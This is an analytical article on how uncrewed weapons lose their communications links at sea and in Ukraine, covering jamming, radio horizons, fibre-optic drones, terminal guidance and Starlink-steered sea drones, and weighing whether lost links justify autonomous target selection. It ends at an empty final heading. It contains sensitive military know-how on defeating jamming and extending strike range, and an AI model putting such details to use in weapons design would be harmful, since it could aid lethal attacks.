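# Lost communications at sea and the case for autonomous weapons in the Pacific

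## Why weapons need a link and what happens when it fails

An uncrewed weapon is a drone, boat, missile or torpedo with nobody aboard. People direct many of these weapons from a distance through a communications channel called a link. The link may use radio, a satellite, a cable or, under water, sound. If it fails during an attack, the weapon can do only what its makers and operators had set it up to do.

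Links fail often in war. Russian and Ukrainian forces routinely jam each other's drones by transmitting noise or false signals that keep a receiver from picking out the one it needs. Military planners expect similar trouble in a war over Taiwan, the self-governed island that China claims. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) expect a Chinese invasion to open with attacks on satellites, computer networks and navigation signals, before China launches any missiles. Some conclude that weapons for the Pacific must be able to find and attack targets without human help. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the same rationale for such weapons, that they could operate where communications are poor or absent. But a lost link does not necessarily mean that a weapon must pick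 its own targets; that depends first on what the link was carrying.

### What a link carries

| Message | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation fix: the weapon's own position | to the weapon | under 100 bits |
| Cue: the target's position, course and speed at launch | to the weapon | under 100 bits |
| In-flight update: a fresh cue | to the weapon | under 100 bits each |
| Images for a person to judge | from the weapon | about 400,000 bits for a compressed photograph, millions of bits per second for video |
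| Permission to attack | to the weapon | a few bits, plus a code that proves who sent it |
| Order to abort | to the weapon | the same |

A complete cue takes 76 bits, of which 43 give latitude and longitude to within about 10 m, 9 give course to the nearest degree, 7 give speed in knots, and 17 give the time of day to the second. Encryption and error correction can make the message several times longer, but it is still tiny. On a slow long-range radio channel of 2,400 bits per second, the bare cue takes about a thirtieth of a second to send, while the photograph takes nearly three minutes. A modest video feed would need about 800 such channels.

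A link is rarely just on or off. Jamming that ruins video may still let through a short message, which the sender can repeat until it arrives. Commands to permit or abort an attack are among the shortest messages, while the images an operator uses to judge whether to attack are by far the longest. An operator on a bad link may therefore be able to send either command while seeing nothing, and has to rely on the weapon's own description of what lies ahead.

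Jamming also prevents an attack by a weapon that needs permission first, but if a weapon attacks unless somebody calls it off, jamming prevents anyone from stopping it. The weapon can't distinguish a blocked abort order from one that nobody sent.

### How links fail at sea

Distance alone breaks many radio links, with no enemy involved. At the frequencies that carry video and other bulky data, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, and the curve of the Earth gets in the way. Geometry gives the limit. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon lies about √(2Rh) away, which for the Earth comes to 3.57√h km with h in metres. Air bends radio waves slightly downwards. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, and the factor rises to about 4.12. The longest clear path between two antennas just grazes the sea between them, so their two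 horizon distances add:

d (km) ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

The entry *radio horizon range (RHR)* in ATIS's telecommunications glossary has the same formula in nautical miles. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (1995), rounds the factor to 4.1 for a single antenna.

For a small attack boat with its antenna 2 m above the water and a ship with an antenna on a 30 m mast, the formula gives a range of 4.12 × (1.41 + 5.48), or about 28 km. Replacing the ship with a relay aircraft at 3,000 m increases the range to 4.12 × (1.41 + 54.77), or about 231 km.

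The 28 km figure is optimistic because the formula assumes a flat sea. *Reflections over the Sea* (2026), a study of radio links for buoys, modelled a transmitter at 2 m in North Atlantic waves. When waves were mostly under 2 m, the transmitter had a clear line of sight even to a receiver at the same height. In rougher water the waves often blocked it, and a receiver 30 m up might not have kept a reliable path.

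How bad this is depends on where the operators are. Walsh (2024), in *The Taiwan Strait*, puts the strait's narrowest width at 130 km; Pettyjohn and Campbell put its width at 170 km. An antenna on a ship's mast reaches about a fifth of the smaller distance. The relay aircraft easily covers either distance, and by the same formula it could fly as low as about 900 m and still reach a boat 130 km away. Defenders on Taiwan can therefore reach across the strait by radio as long as they can keep a relay in the air, which is hard close to Chinese fighters and missiles.

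US forces on Guam are about 2,700 km from Taiwan, nearly twelve times the relay's reach. Bridging that distance would take six evenly spaced aircraft at 3,000 m, and all six would have to survive. Shortwave radio reaches further because the upper atmosphere reflects it back to Earth, but it carries little data, so satellites have to carry most of the traffic.

An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise at the drone's receiver. Radio power in open space falls with the square of distance, so a jammer 10 km from a drone produces a signal there a hundred times stronger than that of an equally powerful transmitter operated from 100 km away. Operators can offset some of this advantage with directional antennas or by hopping between frequencies. The horizon also limits the jammer's range. A jammer on a 30 m mast cannot reach a low boat much beyond the same 28 km, so an enemy who wants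 to jam a large area of sea has to put jammers in the air or spread out many of them.

Satellites and seabed cables are targets too. Stokes and Claffey (2026), in *Thwarting Communications Blackout*, also for CNAS, count 15 cables between Taiwan and the rest of the world. Between 2022 and 2025, people caused 28 cable incidents around Taiwan, three of them suspected or confirmed Chinese sabotage. The order to launch a missile may well travel by cable, though no cable reaches the missile over the open sea, and satellites have far too little capacity to replace the cables. What would happen to these links in a war is still a forecast. Stokes and Claffey note that China has not yet used electronic attack on a significant scale to pressure Taiwan, and that it might spare communications satellites, both for fear of escalation and because it relies on space systems itself.

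Seawater cuts links even when no enemy is jamming them. It absorbs most radio waves within metres, so a submerged drone has to surface, trail a wire or use sound to communicate. Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 km per second, so a signal sent 100 km takes more than a minute to arrive, and it carries very little data.

A force may also cut its own link, because a radio transmission can give away the sender's position. Ships and aircraft that want to stay hidden stop transmitting, a practice called emission control. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) describes a role around Taiwan for undersea drones with enough AI to operate alone while submerged and to keep radio silence. Radio silence limits a surface boat less than jamming does. The boat can still receive a new cue or an order to abort, since receiving a signal does not reveal its position. It mainly gives up sending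 pictures home.

Even with a working link, an operator can't send a missile an updated target position without new information from satellites, patrol aircraft or radars. The Maritime Executive's opinion article *Maritime Surveillance Would Be Key to an Indo-Pacific Conflict* points out that Chinese forces could blind the satellites with lasers, shoot down the aircraft and jam or attack the radars.

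### Losing satellite navigation is a different problem

News reports often confuse GPS jamming with jamming of the link between a weapon and its operators. A GPS receiver works out its position from timed signals broadcast by satellites. Operators don't direct a weapon through those signals, but without them it can't reliably determine where it is. Jamming the link cuts the weapon off from its operators but doesn't affect its ability to find its position. Stokes and Claffey list attacks on navigation systems separately from attacks on communication networks, and either can happen alone. NextGen Defense reported a company trial in which boats and aerial drones made by HavocAI worked together without GPS while an operator stayed in contact with them through a single command system.

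The remedies differ as well. A weapon that has lost GPS can use motion sensors to estimate how far it has travelled, or match its camera images to known features, and neither method involves deciding whom to attack.

### Navigation, terminal guidance and target selection

Engineers and lawyers mostly treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum that covers a machine's ability to direct its own movement and its ability to sense, identify and engage targets. For weapons that lose contact, three degrees need to be distinguished.

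Navigation here means getting from one place to another without a pilot. The US Navy described an example in an October 2026 statement, carried in Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026). A Navy aircraft centre in Maryland flew a small drone through mission tasks and landed it on a pitching vessel without satellite navigation or pilot control. The drone's camera picked out the ship's shape and visual cues on it, and software predicted the deck's rise and fall so that the drone could land softly. Engineers had first tested the vision and control software indoors, over a scale model of a patrol craft. The Navy says the software is ready for operational testing and plans to move it to larger aircraft.

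The drone coped with both losses at once and attacked nothing. But recognising a ship to land on it resembles recognising a ship to hit it. Much of the same software could serve for either, so an observer cannot tell from the technology alone how much authority a weapon has.

Terminal guidance is onboard steering onto a target that a person has already chosen. An operator marks a ship on a screen, the link drops, and the weapon's seeker (its sensor and the software behind it) tracks that ship for the last stretch. Smoke or rough seas can make it difficult for the seeker to stay on the right ship.

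Target selection means that the weapon, rather than a person, chooses the particular ship or group of ships to attack. A weapon can do this without being able to do much else. A sea mine, for example, stays in place but explodes under whichever vessel sets it off.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that "last mile" autonomy is used to describe both weapons that make the final selection themselves, within limits that people set in advance, and weapons that switch to autonomy only when they lose their operators. It quotes a description of a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose software can "automatically capture fixed targets in case of emergency without operator intervention". That could mean finding the tank the operator chose again after an interruption, or it could mean finding any tank. Wood, Robbins and colleagues themselves worry about the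 missile's reliability, because its 800,000 training images would make less than ten hours of film.

US policy makes the same distinction. As the Congressional Research Service explains, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The classification depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is or whether it stays in contact with an operator. A "fire and forget" missile may receive nothing after launch, but it is still semi-autonomous if a person picked its target.

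Some autonomous weapons are supervised, meaning they select their own targets while an operator watches and can stop them. If the link fails, the operator can no longer watch or stop them.

### What a weapon does after contact ends

Designers and operators have to decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses its link. There are four basic kinds of lost-link behaviour.

A weapon can be set to stop when it loses its link. A boat can cut its engine and drift, and a small helicopter drone can hover or land. A missile cannot wait in the air, so it has to destroy itself or dive into the sea. The attack fails, and an enemy who knows about the setting can defeat every such weapon with a jammer.

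A weapon that loses its link can return to its base or to a place where contact was good, if it can navigate and has enough fuel. But it may lead the enemy there, and few missiles can return at all.

A weapon that loses its link can go on to the chosen target. Against a building or a ship at anchor, navigation may be nearly enough. Against a moving ship, the weapon needs a recent cue to the ship's position and a seeker that can find it again, and the older the cue, the larger the area to search. The awkward case, which may be the usual one in the Pacific, arises when several ships are in that area and the weapon has to do some of the choosing itself.

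Alternatively, a weapon that has lost its target, or never had one, can search for something that fits a stored description. This is the only case in which the design leaves target selection entirely to the machine. In the other three, the weapon either attacks nothing or attacks the ship a person picked, provided its seeker can still tell that ship from others nearby.

Anyone who argues that jamming justifies weapons that choose their own targets has to explain why a weapon that loses its link could not simply stop, return or keep going. There may sometimes be a good explanation. A defender who expects to lose contact for days while an invasion fleet is at sea will not be content with boats that drift. But the explanation has to be based on the particular weapon, the distance it must cover and the way its link fails. It also has to show whether communications denial requires autonomy only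 in navigation, or also in terminal guidance or target selection.

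## Fibre-optic drones and terminal guidance in Ukraine

*A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* (Bailey and Kagan, 2024) describes the scale of jamming in Ukraine as unprecedented in combat. One of the weapons jamming has changed most is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small four-rotor helicopter with a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot some kilometres away watches the camera feed and steers the drone into its target.

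### Why the last stretch is the hardest

An FPV drone has two radio links, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that sends video back. If the command link is jammed, the drone stops responding to the controls. If the video link is jammed, the pilot can still steer but can't see where the drone is going. The command receiver is on the drone and the video receiver is near the pilot, so a small jammer beside the target mainly threatens the command link.

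A drone's radio link to its pilot is weakest at the end of the attack, when the drone is furthest from the pilot and closest to the jammer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to about 200–300 m. If a pilot 10 km away and a jammer 200 m away transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal at the drone is 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's.

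The drone also has to descend to hit its target. By the horizon formula, a pilot's antenna on a 5 m mast can reach a drone flying at 100 m from about 50 km away over flat ground. When the drone is 1 m above the ground, the limit is 13 km, and trees, buildings and hills make it much shorter. A pilot can therefore lose the video feed in the final dive even without jamming.

At first both sides tried to build better radio links. Bailey and Kagan describe a race to find new frequencies, hop between them and block the other side's, with major changes spreading along the whole front in as little as two or three weeks. Neither side gained a lasting advantage. In *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025), a drone commander in Ukraine's Azov brigade says his pilots also land a radio repeater on a building's roof before flying a second drone inside.

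### The fibre-optic tether

Russian forces then began flying FPV drones controlled through fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Altman dates this to the spring of 2024, and Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, dates the first large-scale use to that August, in Russia's Kursk region. The drone carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds as it flies, so it doesn't have to drag the cable. Light in the fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator.

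Neither radio jamming nor the horizon affects the fibre-optic link. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* adds that such drones can fly behind mountains or inside thick-walled buildings, and that many can work close together without interfering with each other's signals. They are also harder to find because they transmit no radio signals. However, Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, notes that an enemy can detect and strike FPV pilots even when they use fibre.

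The main drawback of the fibre is its weight. Ukrainian makers typically use fibre 0.25 mm thick, according to Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*. A kilometre of this fibre has a volume of 49 cm³. If a quarter of that is glass and the rest plastic coating, as in ordinary telecommunications fibre, it weighs about 70 g. Fifteen kilometres would then weigh just over 1 kg without the reel. This is consistent with the spools of more than a kilogram described in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026).

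The heavier the fibre and spool, the smaller the warhead a drone can carry. If a drone can lift 3 kg of fibre and warhead together, 15 km of fibre leaves nearly 2 kg for the warhead and 40 km leaves about 200 g. Longer flights need a bigger drone or a lighter spool, and some Ukrainian makers are working on frameless spools.

Ranges have still grown quickly. In May 2025 the Azov commander's unit was using fibre drones effectively at up to 15 km, and he said the Russians were reaching 30 km. Ukrainska Pravda reported that by January 2026 most units worked at 15–25 km and some were learning to fly 40–50 km. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable* reported that a Ukrainian maker, Ptashka Drones, had just released combat footage of strikes that it said took place at up to 50 km. In November 2026, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov,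 2026) relayed a finding by the news outlet The Insider that a Chinese firm was offering Russian buyers reels of 70, 80 and 100 km. The longest costs about $4,515, nearly four times what the Azov commander had paid for a complete drone with a 10 km range. The offer does not prove that anyone has hit a target at 100 km, and Safronov warns that the larger spools may reduce a drone's speed and manoeuvrability as well as its payload.

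Fibre also breaks. One manufacturer told Ukrainska Pravda that a spool is useless if the factory winds the fibre unevenly, kinks it or pulls it too tight. In flight the fibre can tear or snag, and one drone can fly into another's cable. Thicker fibre survives better but weighs more. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that long flights regularly snapped the cable and that the crew then lost the drone, sometimes far short of its target. An engineer in one Ukrainian platoon had built a drone with a backup radio for about $60 extra.

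### Terminal guidance

The other way to deal with jamming is to keep the radio link but have software finish the attack if the link fails. CSIS describes how this works on the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies to the area by video. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jamming. The pilot then finds a target and locks on to it, and the software flies the drone the rest of the way. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinner.

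The simplest software, known as "pixel lock", follows a patch of pixels from one video frame to the next. A shadow or a line of trees can change the patch enough that the software loses the target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, uses a neural network to recognise the vehicle or soldier itself, its founder Yaroslav Azhnyuk says in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck, a second flew the drone, and the neural network kept correcting the truck's outline. The company's TFL-1 module costs under $100 and is in service with about 20 brigades, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

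RBC-Ukraine reported that the TFL-1 steers the drone for the last 400–500 m. ZIR, a kit from another Ukrainian company, locks on from 1 km. Both distances are longer than the 200–300 m that a portable jammer covers, so the pilot can choose the target before the link fails. Against a jammer with a longer range, the pilot may never get a clear enough picture to choose a target.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video of one such attack. The drone loses its signal several times as it approaches. An on-screen message then says it is awaiting target confirmation, and about six seconds later it locks on. ISW reported that Russia's Tyuvik attack drone can similarly strike by itself after operators have determined the target, according to its developers.

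### Hit rates

| Drone | Success rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Radio FPV | 10–20% | Interviewees, to CSIS |
| Radio FPV with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Interviewees, to CSIS |
| Radio FPV in one brigade, before and after adding The Fourth Law's products | 20%, then 80% | The company's founder, to Kyiv Independent |
| FPV with TFL-1, first 20 combat uses | about 50% | The brigade that flew them, in UAS Vision |
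| Radio FPV, Azov unit, 2025 | can fall to 30% | The unit's commander, to Altman |
| Fibre FPV, Azov unit, 2025 | about 50% | The unit's commander, to Altman |
| Ukrainian fibre FPV, up to 15 km | 10–30% | A drone maker, to Militarnyi |
| Ukrainian fibre FPV with a 10 km spool | up to 50% | A drone maker, to Militarnyi |
| Russian fibre FPV, up to 20 km | 80% | The same maker, citing intercepted radio traffic |

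None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, and the highest ones for terminal guidance come from the seller or from interviews in which manufacturers took part. Some figures are for drones that reached the target and others for drones that hit it. The Azov commander gave 50% for both, and he counted only drones that worked properly to begin with. The TFL-1 succeeded ten times out of ten in trials, but only about half the time in combat. Ten hits in 20 attacks is too small a sample to estimate the rate precisely, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

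Oleksii Babenko of the drone maker Vyriy attributes Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones to better components. He says that many Ukrainian drones send the control signal at a wavelength that fades faster in glass, and that Russian transmitters are twice as powerful. If he is right, a low success rate at 15 km is partly due to cheap parts and may not be a limit of the method.

The strongest evidence against terminal guidance comes from a weapons officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment. He told Watling that his pilots would never use pixel lock while they still had video, because it made them far less effective against most targets. Watling found that Ukrainian operators generally saw a benefit only against targets with a regular outline, such as air-defence systems, jammer antennas and other drones.

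This can be consistent with the makers' figures. In an invented example, the link survives to the end in 30 of 100 attacks and a pilot with video hits 60% of the time, which gives 18 hits. If software takes over in the 70 attacks where the link fails and hits half the time, the total rises to 53. Pilots would still be right to keep control in the other 30, because handing over would mean three fewer hits. Software that is worse than a pilot can therefore nearly triple the success rate. The size of the gain depends on how often the link fails, which the published rates mostly omit.

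### How many drones use each answer

Fibre-optic drones went from a rarity to a large part of the Ukrainian arsenal in little more than a year, though the available counts cover different groups of drones. In May 2025 fibre guided under 5% of the Azov commander's drones, and good fibre drones had a waiting list of two to three months. In January 2026 Serhii Melnyk, who heads an analysis section at Ukraine's 69th centre, told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre drones were at most 15% of all drones along the front. In April Pavlo Palisa, deputy head of the president's office, said that fibre accounted for 32% of the strike drones Ukraine used each day, against 24% on the Russian side (Khomenko, 2026, *Ukraine Outpaces Russia in Drone War, Deploying 30% More Strike UAVs*). His figure leaves out reconnaissance drones, which may explain part of the increase over Melnyk's. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026)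 reports that by September the fibre share in the National Guard, one part of Ukraine's forces, had risen from about a fifth to 70%.

The figures for terminal guidance are orders and goals, which are weaker evidence of use. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Drone Wars*, from a British politician's newsletter, The Reset, says that half of the drones bought in 2025 were meant to have some AI guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range winged drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* sets a goal of putting computer vision and AI on every drone at the front.

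### Could a tether work at sea?

At 70 g per kilometre, the fibre on a typical 20 km front-line spool weighs 1.4 kg. A 100 km length weighs 7 kg, and 170 km, the larger estimate of the Taiwan Strait's width, weighs about 12 kg. Hanacek and Richards estimate in *The Arsenal of Autonomy* that carrying even a 10-pound (4.5 kg) payload across the strait would generally take a petrol-powered drone weighing several hundred pounds. The fibre for 170 km weighs more than two and a half times that payload, even without a warhead, so a drone that could carry it would no longer be cheap or small.

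Defenders on Taiwan would not have to reach the far side of the strait, though, because an invasion fleet has to come to them. The 50 km range that some Ukrainian crews achieve would cover the last part of the crossing. A drone launched from Guam, 2,700 km away, would need about 190 kg of fibre, and the light would fade out long before it reached the other end.

A boat could easily carry 12 kg of fibre, but keeping the fibre intact would be difficult. The Ukrainian success rates come from flights over land, where the cable comes to rest on the ground or in trees, whereas at sea it would keep moving. A rough drag calculation suggests that fibre this light falls through the air at about 1.5 m per second. From a drone at 50 m, it would take about half a minute to come down, and a wind of 10 m per second would carry it more than 300 m, perhaps across the path of another vessel. The fibre is denser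 than seawater, so it would then sink slowly while waves and currents pulled on it.

A moving launch ship adds to the strain on the fibre. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes an hour to cover 100 km, during which a ship at 15 knots travels 28 km. The ship must either wait, which is dangerous, or unwind a second spool of its own and keep the line clear of its propellers.

Submarines have long guided torpedoes in a similar way, through a wire or fibre that unwinds from spools in the torpedo and at the submarine. Because both ends unwind, the line lies almost still in the water and isn't dragged. It also stays below the worst of the waves. Even so, the submarine has to limit its speed and turns while it is guiding the torpedo, and the published range of Germany's fibre-guided DM2A4 is only around 50 km. In 2009, civilian researchers used a hair-thin fibre up to about 40 km long to guide the uncrewed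 submersible *Nereus* to the bottom of the Mariana Trench.

If its guidance wire breaks, a torpedo such as the US Navy's Mark 48 can continue on its own sonar, but it may home in on a ship its crew didn't intend to hit. Navies have accepted that risk for decades. Designers still have to decide what a tethered weapon should do after it loses contact.

### Have any drones chosen their own targets?

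So far, the war in Ukraine gives little support to the claim that jamming forces armies to let weapons choose their own targets. New frequencies, repeaters and fibre all restored the link between pilot and drone, and most of the autonomy that Ukraine added begins after a pilot has picked the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on which targets to select and engage. The ministry has an obvious interest in saying so, but outside accounts mostly agree. DroneXL (2026) wrote in July that a person picks every target at the level of autonomy The Fourth Law's modules had reached. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI programmer in the National Guard described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy".

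There are signs of a move towards more autonomy. CSIS reports that ZIR's software can accept a mission to find and attack targets inside a set zone without communications, and presents this as part of the company's work towards full autonomy. In the most recent report, Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This is credible evidence that the capability exists, but it doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv used it, since "autonomous guidance" could equally mean navigation without satellites.

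Poor technology may also explain Ukraine's restraint on full autonomy as much as a lack of need does. CSIS concluded that AI was not yet good enough for full autonomy. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that drones could tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Better cameras and computers could change that. But much of the demand for autonomy has little to do with jamming. Azhnyuk wants full autonomy mainly to multiply Ukraine's FPV forces a hundredfold, and Ukraine is short of pilots whether or not the drones' links work.

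Ukraine's attacks deep inside Russia are the flights most like those in a Pacific war. CSIS describes the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that has hit Russian oil refineries, and an operator whose target was over 1,250 km away. Such drones can follow a route of more than 1,000 waypoints by comparing the ground below with stored images. People choose the target beforehand and give the operator a 15–20 page plan. The final approach is still mainly manual, and Ukrainian officials would not say how the link between drone and operator survives at that distance. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine does not intend to let these drones select targets any time soon, because they spend so long over Russian cities.

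Unlike a refinery, some targets may move before a drone arrives. For these, Ukraine has tested a way to pass on a person's choice of target without a continuous link. A reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the same car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered without help from its operators. The Kyiv Independent says the method could extend terminal guidance to 100 km or more, though it was still being tested.

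## Satellite-controlled drone boats in the Black Sea and off California

Ukraine's sea drones are small uncrewed boats packed with explosives. Operators steer them into ships using onboard cameras. Ukraine lost most of its traditional naval vessels in 2022 and built the boats to fight Russia's blockade of its coast, according to *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, a summary of reporting by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The boats have since attacked ships hundreds of kilometres away, well beyond the reach of a fibre-optic cable or a direct radio link.

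### How operators steer a boat beyond the horizon

The best-known model, the Magura V5, is about 5.5 m long and 1.5 m wide. It can travel about 830 km at a cruising speed of 40 km/h, which takes nearly 21 hours. According to Janes, a defence publisher, it carries 320 kg and its hull rises 0.5 m above the waterline.

The boat's low hull makes it hard to see, but it also keeps the antenna close to the water, which limits radio range. By the horizon formula, an antenna 0.5 m above a flat sea can reach a 30 m mast from about 25 km, a small fraction of the distance the boat can travel. Janes lists two ways to communicate beyond the horizon: a satellite terminal, such as one for SpaceX's Starlink internet service, or a mesh radio with an airborne repeater.

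With Starlink, the boat's terminal sends compressed video to a satellite about 550 km overhead. The satellite passes it to a ground station, directly or through other satellites, and the internet carries it to the operator. Steering commands travel the other way. Bossi (*New STARLINK V5 terminals in Ukraine?*, 2026) describes the traffic as images, commands and telemetry (the boat's reports on its own condition). Sidharth Kaushal of the London think tank RUSI told Reuters (*Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine*, 2025) that operators use the video to classify targets as well as to steer.

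Starlink's low orbit makes the boats easier to steer. Older communications satellites sit about 36,000 km up, so sending a picture to the operator and a command back takes nearly half a second. A boat attacking at 75 km/h covers 10 m in that time. With Starlink, the delay is usually less than a tenth of a second, in which the boat covers about 2 m. The longer delay would rarely make a boat miss a large ship, but it makes dodging gunfire or hitting a particular part of the hull harder.

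A mesh radio passes the signal from one drone to the next. Russia has used mesh radios too, in an attack on a passenger train in Zhytomyr, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026). At sea, a repeater flying at 1,000 m midway between the boat and a 30 m mast ashore could connect them over about 285 km, slightly less than the roughly 300 km from Odesa to Sevastopol, the Russian fleet's main base in Crimea. A repeater at 3,000 m could extend the range to about 475 km, if it survived that close to Russian air defences.

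### Attacks on Sevastopol, the *Tsesar Kunikov* and the *Merkury*

On 29 October 2022 Ukraine attacked Russian warships at Sevastopol with aerial drones and, by Russia's count, seven drone boats. Footage from the boats' cameras showed them weaving under fire and closing on a warship. Any recording on board would have been destroyed when a boat exploded, so the footage must have been sent over a working link.

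On 14 February 2024, Magura boats sank the *Tsesar Kunikov*, a Russian landing ship, off Crimea's southern coast. The ship was about 350 km from Odesa in a straight line, but farther by sea because the boats had to go around the peninsula. Ukraine again released video from boats on their final run. Maguras attack in groups of three to five, and live video lets the operator of a later boat see where the first one hit and aim for the same hole.

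*Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port* (Höller, 2026) reports that sea drones struck the corvette *Merkury* at its mooring in Benghazi, far outside the Black Sea, on 22 November 2026 and left it mostly under water. President Zelenskyy said the operation used seven Ukrainian-made boats. Benghazi is about 1,800 km from Odesa, more than twice a Magura's range, so the boats either started from somewhere closer or had a longer range. The attack was part of a wider campaign. UNITED24 Media's *Beyond the Black Sea* counted five Russian military-linked vessels hit in 12 days, from the Baltic to the Mediterranean.

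The *Merkury* is weaker evidence of remote steering than the other two because it was stationary at its berth, and a boat that could navigate to the right spot in the harbour might have hit it without help. The *Tsesar Kunikov* was at sea, and the video from the boats shows that their operators could see what they were attacking.

A drone boat can also extend the reach of other weapons. TechRadar's *Ukraine hits Russian Crimea targets with unmanned ship carrying FPV drones* reports that a Magura carried small attack drones towards Crimea, where they struck parts of two Russian radar systems, according to Ukrainian officials.

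### The boats that lost contact near Crimea

Russia did not cause the best-known failure of the satellite link, in September 2022. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described Ukrainian sea drones that lost their connection as they approached the Russian fleet at Sevastopol and washed ashore harmlessly. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea. He corrected this after publication, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had refused their request to extend it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Ukrainian officials replied that his refusal let Russian ships keep firing missiles at Ukrainian cities.

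Reuters has reported a separate incident in which Musk switched off service to Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory. In the Crimean case, according to the corrected account, the boats left the coverage area and drifted, and nobody cut the link during the attack. The harm to Ukraine went beyond the failed attack, because the enemy can study a boat that drifts ashore intact. A boat that washed up near Sevastopol that month had a Starlink antenna visible near its stern.

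There is little public evidence that Russian jamming has ever broken the satellite link to a Ukrainian boat during an attack. Russia does jam Starlink on land. In November 2026 Ukraine said it had hit a Starlink jammer in Donetsk Oblast. Ukrainian units had hunted these jammers since Russia resumed using them that year, according to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast*.

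Ukraine's boats have nonetheless become less successful. The Maritime Executive's *Russia is Fitting its Drone Boats With Illicit Starlink Terminals* (2026) cites two naval officers from a coalition that supports Ukraine, who said the success rate had plummeted against new Russian countermeasures. Those could include guns, helicopters and harbour barriers as well as jammers, so the decline doesn't show that the link is failing. However, both sides are experimenting with fibre-optic control for long-range boats. Trailing glass fibre through the sea is cumbersome, so they probably don't expect the satellite link to keep working there indefinitely.

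In October 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, showed journalists an upgraded drone boat called the Sea Baby, with a claimed range of over 1,500 km, AI-assisted targeting to tell friend from foe, and several ways to destroy itself to avoid capture. "AI-assisted" could mean that software labels a vessel for an operator to judge, or that the software makes the judgement. The SBU's operators drove the boats from a van full of screens, which fits the first reading better. The self-destruct systems address the risk of capture exposed by the boats stranded in 2022, without letting software choose what to attack.

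### Russia loses Starlink

Russia's own sea drones lost communications more completely. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink on 1 February 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. After that, only registered terminals worked in the region. The block disrupted Russia's plans to use more uncrewed boats that year, Khomenko reports in *Losing Starlink Broke Down Russia’s Plans for Black Sea Drone Fleet Campaign*.

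Russia responded to losing its satellite link by looking for more Starlink terminals, although the loss might have pushed it towards boats that choose their own targets. Some Russian units had tried to pay Ukrainian civilians to register terminals for them. On 23 June, Russia sent several boats with illicit Starlink terminals towards Ukraine's southwestern coast, and Ukrainian forces destroyed them all at sea. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine eliminates Russian unmanned boats powered by Starlink, official says* that Russia had no other long-range control system.

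Most of this account comes from Beskrestnov, who works for one side. The account also doesn't prove that Russia saw no use for autonomous boats, since Russia may have been unable to build good ones. But two navies have lost satellite control of their boats, and both kept looking for ways to stay in contact.

### The outages off California

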